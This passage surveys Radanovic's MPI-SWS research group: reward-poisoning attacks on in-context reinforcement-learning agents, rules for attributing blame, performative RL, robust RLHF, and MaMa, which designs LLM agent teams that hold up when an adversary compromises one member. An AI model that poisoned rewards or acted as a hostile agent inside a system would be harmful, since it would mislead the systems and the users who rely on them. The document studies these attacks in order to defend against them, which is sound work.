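Some newer agents keep learning after training. A Decision-Pretrained Transformer (DPT), for example, is a neural network trained on many similar tasks. On a new task, it predicts the best next action from the record of its actions and rewards so far, while its internal settings stay fixed. An attacker who corrupts that record can mislead the DPT long after training. Language-model agents have the same weakness.

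In *Robust In-Context Reinforcement Learning Under Reward Poisoning Attacks*, Sasnauskas, Yalın and Radanović (2026) train the network together with its attackers. Each of 200 tasks has an attacker that learns to lower the agent's true reward and is penalized for overly large changes. The agent learns to predict the best action from the corrupted record.

In the main test, the agent chooses 500 times among five options with unknown average payoffs, and the attacker corrupts 40% of the rewards. The table gives total regret, so lower is better. Thompson sampling is a standard method for such problems, and crUCB is another method, designed to resist corrupted rewards.

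| Method | Attack trained against this method | Random attack | No attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPT trained with attackers | 24.2 | 38.7 | 13.0 |
| Ordinary DPT | 59.4 | 37.2 | 11.5 |
| Thompson sampling | 94.3 | 34.2 | 8.7 |
| crUCB | 82.5 | 31.8 | 15.8 |

The improvement in the first column is large. In the second column, oddly, the new agent does worse under random corruption than under an attack designed to hurt it, and worse than crUCB. This suggests that it has learned to counter a particular style of attack, and that the trained attackers are not the worst it could face.

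A test with attackers that adapt to the agent's past behaviour supports the same conclusion. The agent's regret against them was 88.1, no better than crUCB's 85.1. Training against adaptive attackers reduced it to 37.1 but raised regret with no attack from about 14 to 21.

The approach also worked in small simulated worlds where the agent must find its way to a goal, although in one of them an older method came close after 100 practice rounds. A bigger limitation is that training requires someone to supply the correct actions. When Sasnauskas and colleagues replaced 30% of these with the second-best option, regret in the main test rose from 24.2 to 41.2.

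### Dividing the blame

Even a well-defended team of agents can do badly, and people will then want to know which agents were responsible. Stelios Triantafyllou, also at MPI-SWS, is first author of the group's main papers on this question. In *On Blame Attribution for Accountable Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2021) compare rules for dividing a team's loss among its agents, where the loss is the gap between what the team earns on average and the most it could have earned.

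In an invented example whose numbers follow from the paper's formulas, Ana and Ben are baking together. A loaf with yeast is worth 10, a loaf without yeast is worth 2, and flatbread is worth 4 with or without it. Ana forgets the yeast. Ben can bake the loaf anyway, for a loss of 8, or make flatbread, for a loss of 6.

| Rule | Ben bakes the loaf | Ben makes flatbread |
|---|---|---|
| Shapley value | Ana 7, Ben 1 | Ana 3, Ben 3 |
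| Marginal contribution | Ana 8, Ben 2 | Ana 0, Ben 0 |
| Average participation | Ana 4, Ben 2 | Ana 1, Ben 1 |

The Shapley value, a standard tool from game theory, is based on a hypothetical in which the agents correct their behaviour one after another. Each agent's blame is the improvement its correction brings, averaged over all possible orders. The blame always adds up to the loss. But when Ben makes the best of Ana's mistake, his blame triples and hers falls by more than half, which gives Ben a poor incentive.

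Marginal contribution blames each agent for the amount it could have gained if it alone had changed its behavior. This gives Ben the right incentive, but the total blame is 10 units for a loss of 8 in one case and zero for a loss of 6 in the other.

Triantafyllou and colleagues prove that no rule for assigning blame can have all the properties one would want. The blame should add up to the loss, agents in the same position should get the same blame, and an agent who could make no difference should get none. An agent's blame also should not rise because they switched to something at least as good for the team.

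The baking example shows why, if we make the loaf without yeast worth 4 as well. If Ben bakes that loaf, nothing he could change would help, whether or not Ana corrects her mistake, so he should get no blame. If he makes flatbread, neither of them can improve the result alone, so they are in the same position and should get 3 each. Ben's blame rises from 0 to 3, although the result is just as good.

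The team's own rule, average participation, takes each possible group of agents and divides what that group could have gained equally among the members who can make a difference. It then averages these shares over all the groups. In the table, Ben's blame falls when he rescues the meal. The rule never assigns more blame than the loss, but it often assigns much less (only 2 of the 6 units in the flatbread case). That may be acceptable for encouraging good behaviour, but it is a drawback for explaining what went wrong.

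An investigator may also have only an estimate of how the agents behave. In simulations, using that estimate to calculate the Shapley value typically blamed an agent too much. The paper proposes giving each agent the lowest blame consistent with the evidence, in the spirit of the jurist William Blackstone's view that it is better to let ten guilty people escape than to punish one innocent person. This leaves more of the loss unexplained when the evidence is less certain.

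### What counts as a cause

These rules deal with average performance, but an accident investigator usually wants to know about one event. In *Actual Causality and Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes*, Triantafyllou, Singla and Radanovic (2022) ask which actions caused a particular outcome.

In one of their examples, a bodyguard suspects a poisoning and puts an antidote in the victim's water. The assassin sees this and poisons the wine, killing the victim. Under an influential definition by Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl, the bodyguard's choice is a cause of death, because if we hold the poison in the wine fixed, an antidote in the wine would have saved the victim. But the assassin poisoned the wine only because the antidote was in the water, and would otherwise have poisoned the water.

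The new definition takes into account what each agent knew when it acted. It starts from a smallest set of actions that would have to change for the outcome to change. An action in that set counts as a cause only if the agent would still have had the same information in the altered scenario. The other actions in the set are background conditions. In the example, changing the assassin's action alone is enough to save the victim, so the bodyguard's action is not a cause.

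The paper also closes a loophole in an earlier measure of responsibility. Suppose an assassin has two chances to poison a glass and succeeds the first time, but would have tried again after a failure. The earlier measure gives this assassin half the responsibility of one with no back-up plan, because two actions would have to change to save the victim. The new measure assigns full responsibility to both assassins.

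In simulated games of Goofspiel, a card game, correcting for the problems that Triantafyllou and colleagues identify changed the players' responsibility by a total of up to 50% to 112%, depending on the measure, so the choice of definition matters a great deal. The test doesn't establish that their definition is right, because it counts violations of principles they proposed. The method also needs a complete causal model of what happened, and several models can fit the same data but give different predictions of what would have happened otherwise. Searching for causes also takes a lot of computation, and *Towards Computationally Efficient Responsibility Attribution in Decentralized Partially Observable MDPs* (2023), by Triantafyllou and Radanovic, uses a tree search to speed it up.

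### How one decision leads to an outcome

Triantafyllou, Sukovic and colleagues (2024) study how a decision affected an outcome, not just whether it did, in *Counterfactual Effect Decomposition in Multi-Agent Sequential Decision Making*, presented at the ICML conference in 2025. In their example, a clinician and an AI assistant together treat a simulated patient with sepsis, and the treatment fails. Had the clinician overruled the AI at step 10 and given drugs to raise blood pressure instead of mechanical ventilation, the treatment would have had an 82% chance of success.

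Part of this effect comes from what the clinician and the AI would have done afterwards, and part from the change in the patient's condition. To separate them, the method estimates what would happen if both acted as they would have after the better decision, but the decision itself never reached the patient. In the example, their changed actions alone raise the chance of success by about 37 points, or 45.6% of the effect. The remaining 54.4% is attributed to the change in the patient's condition. The method then divides the first part between the clinician and the AI using the Shapley value, and the second among the patient's successive states according to how much knowing each one would reduce the uncertainty about the effect.

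The two percentages can depend on which effect is calculated first. Suppose a second drug works only if the patient has had the first, and the better decision would have led to both. Neither change achieves anything without the other, so the method, which starts with the later decisions, credits the whole effect to the patient's condition. Starting with the patient's condition would be equally reasonable, but would credit the whole effect to the later decisions. An investigator could therefore get a different answer about how much the AI's later advice mattered.

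## Changing environments, human feedback and language-model agents (2023–2026)

Radanovic's work on blame and causes lets the agents' choices change but keeps the rules of the environment fixed. His next line of research allows the rules to change too. His main collaborator on it was Debmalya Mandal, who appears on 16 works in the MPI-SWS publication list, starting with a 2017 paper on fairness. Mandal completed a doctorate at Harvard under Parkes, then held postdocs at Columbia University and at MPI-SWS, where Radanovic was the mentor. Paper bylines list Mandal at MPI-SWS in February 2023 and at the University of Warwick by November 2024. Mandal is now an assistant professor at Warwick and lists the alignment of large AI systems as a current interest.

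### When a policy changes its own environment

Recommender systems change the preferences they learn, and self-driving cars change how pedestrians and other drivers behave. A policy that worked well in an environment before deployment may therefore work less well afterwards. *Performative Reinforcement Learning* (Mandal, Triantafyllou and Radanovic, 2022; published at ICML 2023) models this formally by making the rewards and transition probabilities depend on the deployed policy.

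The paper has an example with one state and two actions, which we can turn into a video site that shows documentaries and sitcoms. Viewers tire of documentaries as their share θ grows, so a documentary earns 0.5 − 0.2θ and a sitcom earns 0.5 + 0.2θ. The average is highest, at 0.525, when a quarter of the shows are documentaries. But an engineer who retrains the system on data from that mix will see that documentaries earn 0.45 and sitcoms 0.55, and will drop the documentaries. Sitcoms then earn only 0.5, because viewers no longer find them a welcome change. A documentary would also earn 0.5, so retraining on the new data would not favor bringing any back.

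The all-sitcom policy is performatively stable, meaning it is a best policy for the environment it produces. The policy with a quarter documentaries is performatively optimal, meaning it earns the most once we count the environment's response. Mandal and colleagues look for stable policies and ask when repeated retraining will find one.

Retraining can also cycle instead of converging. To prevent this, the learner's objective includes a penalty of λ/2 times the sum of the squares of how often the policy visits each state and takes each action there. The penalty discourages the policy from concentrating on a few states and actions, so a small change in the rewards causes only a small change in the policy. If the video site makes a single choice per viewer, retraining changes the share of documentaries from θ to ½ − 0.2θ/λ, or to zero if that is negative. Each round multiplies the distance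 from the stable share by 0.2/λ, so retraining converges if λ is above 0.2.

| Penalty strength λ | Result of repeated retraining | Average reward |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Alternates between 0% and 50% documentaries | 0.500 |
| 0.4 | Settles at 33% | 0.522 |
| 1 | Settles at 42% | 0.514 |

The general theorem has the same form. Let ε_r and ε_p be the most that the rewards and the transition probabilities can change per unit of change in the learner's behaviour, *S* the number of states and γ the discount factor. Retraining converges to a stable policy if

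λ > 12·*S*^(3/2)·(2ε_r + 5*S*ε_p)/(1 − γ)⁴.

The proof is harder than for the video site because changing the transitions also changes which patterns of visits are possible. The researchers therefore switch to an equivalent problem about the value of each state, where the set of possible solutions stays the same from round to round.

The condition is extremely cautious. With ten states, γ = 0.9, fixed transitions and ε_r = 0.01, it requires λ above about 76,000. If each step earns at most 1, the total discounted reward cannot exceed 10, so the policy would hardly depend on the rewards under a penalty that large.

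In simulations, much weaker penalties were enough. One agent steered across a grid towards a goal. Other agents, each planning with a slightly wrong map, could override it by giving up some reward, much like the driver in the Harvard work. With λ = 1, retraining converged when the others responded smoothly to the first agent's policy and failed to converge when they responded very sharply. Even with a smooth response, it failed if λ was too small. The simulations support the theorem's general pattern, but its numbers are a poor guide to how strong the penalty must be.

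Mandal and colleagues also prove convergence for a learner that sees only data from the policy it has deployed, as it would in practice. This requires the deployed policy to try, at least occasionally, the actions the next policy will rely on. For example, a site that never shows documentaries can't learn how viewers would respond to them. *Performative Reinforcement Learning with Linear Markov Decision Process* (Mandal and Radanović, 2024) extends this work, proving similar results for environments with too many states to treat one by one.

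A stable policy can still perform poorly, but the paper bounds how far it falls short of the optimum, and the bound shrinks to zero as the environment becomes less responsive. In *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning*, Chen and Huang (2025) object that this work and its extensions seek a stable policy when the real goal is an optimal one. Their method makes small trial changes to the policy, estimates how each affects the reward after the environment has responded, and adjusts the policy in the direction that raises the reward. They prove that it reaches the optimum in a reasonable number of steps if the penalty is strong enough relative to the environment's response.

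That optimum takes the penalty into account, so it may not be the policy with the highest reward. Another drawback is that, for each trial change, the video site would have to show real viewers slightly more or fewer documentaries and wait for their tastes to adjust.

### Human feedback and unfamiliar questions

An environment can also change for reasons unrelated to the policy. Developers often train language models on people's judgements of which of two answers is better. They first fit a reward model, which tends to score the preferred answer higher. They then train the language model to give high-scoring answers while staying fairly close to the original model. If most of the judgements concern small talk, the scores may be unreliable when users start asking about mathematics.

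Ordinary training minimizes the average error on the collected examples. In *Distributionally Robust Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, Mandal, Sasnauskas and Radanović (2025) instead minimize the highest average error that can result from moving up to a share ρ of the total weight from some examples to others. With ρ = 0.2, up to a fifth of the weight can move.

This requires only a small change to existing software. For each batch of examples, the program finds the permitted weights that make the error largest, then takes the usual training step with those weights. In a batch of five comparisons with errors of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.4 and 1, the ordinary average is 0.4. With ρ = 0.2, all of the easiest comparison's weight moves to the hardest, and the weighted average rises to 0.58. With ρ at 0.8 or more, the hardest comparison gets all the weight.

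The researchers also use this reweighting to train the language model and in direct preference optimization (DPO), a popular method that skips the separate reward model. They prove that the reward-model training approaches the best worst-case result if rewards are a weighted sum of known features. Neural networks do not meet this condition, so the researchers expect only that training them will reach a point where small adjustments bring no further improvement.

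They trained reward models based on Gemma 2B, a small Google model, on 400,000 examples. They then tested the models on RewardBench, a benchmark of answer pairs in which one answer is known to be better. The table gives the percentage of pairs judged correctly, averaged over five runs.

| Training | All categories | Reasoning | Hard chat questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.3 | 66.8 | 45.0 |
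| ρ = 0.1 | 72.7 | 68.9 | 44.3 |
| ρ = 0.2 | 72.9 | 71.4 | 42.5 |
| ρ = 0.4 | 61.0 | 52.1 | 33.5 |
| ρ = 1 | 46.4 | 44.7 | 32.3 |

The best overall gain, 0.6 points, is about the size of the standard errors (0.4 and 0.5), so it could easily be due to chance. The gain of 4.6 points on reasoning is more promising, but the loss of 2.5 points on hard chat questions is statistically clearer because those scores varied less between runs. Large values of ρ seriously hurt performance, because a model trained to handle almost any mix of questions learns from very few examples in each batch.

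Reasoning also improved when the researchers trained the language model itself, from 45.9% to 55.9% with ρ = 0.1. This was a single run, and the gain came entirely from one of seven groups of questions, which makes up half of the reasoning score. Accuracy on that group rose from 14.1% to 38.3%, still below the 50% expected from a coin toss, and accuracy on the other six fell. Mandal and colleagues say they do not know why their method would help reasoning, and these results leave some doubt that it does in general.

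The evidence for DPO is better. On MT-Bench, a set of questions unlike the training data, accuracy rose from 61.1% to 64.4% with ρ = 0.4. On another unfamiliar set, about helpful, honest and harmless answers, the best ρ was 0.8 and the gain was smaller, from 69.2% to 70.6%. The best ρ therefore depends on both the method and the test, which makes it hard for developers to choose one, since they don't know in advance what people will ask.

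Focusing on the hardest examples is also risky because some may be hard only due to wrong labels. In a separate paper, Mandal, Radanovic and others adapt learning from human feedback to handle data in which an attacker has corrupted a limited share of the comparisons.

### Designing a team that can withstand a bad member

Language-model agents are increasingly combined in agentic systems, where they exchange messages and use tools to complete a task, such as planning and booking a trip. Because these agents can send emails and spend money, one faulty or hostile agent can do real damage.

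Jonathan Nöther studies this problem at MPI-SWS. Nöther began a doctorate in October 2024, advised by Singla and Radanovic, after two years as a research assistant in Singla's group. In 2025 the three released BAD-ACTS, a benchmark for how well agentic systems withstand a hostile agent among their members.

Their next paper is about designing safer systems. Nöther, Singla and Radanovic (2026), in *MaMa*, presented at ICML 2026, treat design as a game between a leader and a follower. The leader, called the Meta-Agent, chooses the agents, their instructions and tools, and which of them can talk to each other. The follower, the Meta-Adversary, sees the design and takes over a fixed number of agents, usually one, in whatever way makes the system least safe. The leader has to choose a design with this response in mind, just as the AI helper in the Harvard work committed to a policy knowing how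 the person would respond. It maximizes

quality without an attack + η · safety under the worst attack,

where η is the weight given to safety. Suppose one design scores 4.5 for quality and 1.5 for safety, and another scores 4 for both. The first wins if η is below 0.2 and the second if it is above. Nöther and colleagues set η to 1.

No one can solve this game exactly, so a language model plays each side and searches for good moves. The search starts from simple systems with common safeguards, such as giving each agent only the tools it needs. It then runs for 25 rounds:

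1. The Meta-Agent receives an earlier design, picked at random but with better odds for high-scoring ones. It also sees feedback on the design's quality and the five most damaging attacks found against it.
2. It makes one change, such as adding an agent, rewriting an agent's instructions or changing who speaks next.
3. The new system does its task without interference, and a model judge rates the quality of the result from 1 to 5.
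4. The Meta-Adversary tries 25 attacks, learning from its earlier attempts, and a second judge rates safety on the same scale.
5. The design and its results go into an archive.

At the end, the design with the highest combined score wins. In the winning designs, one agent often requests an action, another drafts it and a third approves it. Agents also watch each other and try to repair any damage, so a bad agent has fewer chances to act alone.

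The researchers tested the method in six simulated environments, four from BAD-ACTS and two from AgentDojo, another benchmark for the security of AI agents. They compared it with Guardian Agents, which monitor a system and stop it when they detect a harmful action, and with a version of their method that has no adversary and optimizes only for quality. The new designs were safer under attack than both alternatives in all six environments, with little or no loss of quality. The table gives scores for the four BAD-ACTS environments.

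| Environment | Safety of initial system, no attack | Safety of initial system, attacked | Safety of MaMa design, attacked | Quality of MaMa design, no attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 4.89 | 1.66 | 3.81 | 4.1 |
| Personal assistant | 4.31 | 1.53 | 3.75 | 3.4 |
| Financial articles | 4.29 | 2.46 | 4.26 | 3.8 |
| Code generation | 4.65 | 3.20 | 4.63 | 3.6 |

Each safety score is the average of the five least safe runs or attacks. (In another comparison in the paper, the MaMa design's safety score for the personal assistant is 4.0.) Compared with the initial system, quality stayed about the same in travel planning and rose in the other three environments.

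All of these scores depend on the two judges. Nöther and colleagues labelled 50 random episodes by hand and measured their agreement with the judges using a weighted kappa, where 0 means no better than chance and 1 means perfect. The kappa was 0.88 for safety and 0.80 for quality, which is close agreement. However, the search keeps the highest-scoring designs, including any that the judges overrate, and a random sample of 50 episodes may contain few of those cases.

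A second test is somewhat reassuring because it uses fixed rules to check whether a particular harmful action occurred. The table shows how often that action happened.

| Environment | Initial safeguards | Guardian Agents | MaMa design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Travel planning | 56% | 52% | 17% |
| Personal assistant | 39% | 31% | 15% |
| Financial articles | 9% | 6% | 5% |
| Code generation | 47% | 45% | 25% |

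The improvement is large everywhere except in financial articles, so it does not just reflect the judges' opinions. But even the improved systems carried out the harmful action in about a quarter of code-generation cases.

The attacks have a similar limitation, because the "worst attack" in the formula is only the worst that a language model found in 25 attempts. The safety scores are therefore optimistic estimates of the true worst case. More attempts rarely produced much stronger attacks, according to the paper, but a more capable attacker might find them.

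The designs remained effective when the researchers changed the models. They tested two attacking models and four agent models in each of the four environments, and average safety stayed between 3.73 and 4.93. One attacker was slightly stronger than the model used during design, but both were open models with 27 to 32 billion parameters, far less capable than the best systems of late 2026.

Most designs also stayed safe with up to three compromised agents, although the search had prepared them for only one. Preparing for three from the start lowered the personal assistant's quality from 3.4 to 1.5 and raised safety scores in only two of the four environments. The search takes two to five days per environment on the researchers' hardware.

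In the paper's impact statement, Nöther and colleagues argue that the risk of building an automated attacker is "minimal", because their adversary needs much more control over a system than attackers in earlier work. They also argue that the social benefit of safer systems outweighs the risk, and hope the paper will raise awareness of the need for safeguards. The argument about control is convincing for attacks by outsiders, but less so for attacks by insiders who can already change an agent's instructions.

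### Present role and public statements

Radanovic still works at MPI-SWS. IMPRS-TRUST, a Max Planck graduate school for trustworthy computing, lists his field as multi-agent systems in its *Faculty* list. On his homepage, he invites students to apply to his group but does not list its current members. The DFG grant funded his work on the human-feedback paper and MaMa.

He does not appear to have given an interview, signed an open letter or published an opinion piece about AI safety or regulation. MPI-SWS's *News 2026* includes an interview with Krishna Gummadi, a director of the institute, about the benefits and risks of AI agents, but has no item on Radanovic. He weighs the risks of his own research against its benefits most clearly in the MaMa impact statement, co-written with Nöther and Singla.
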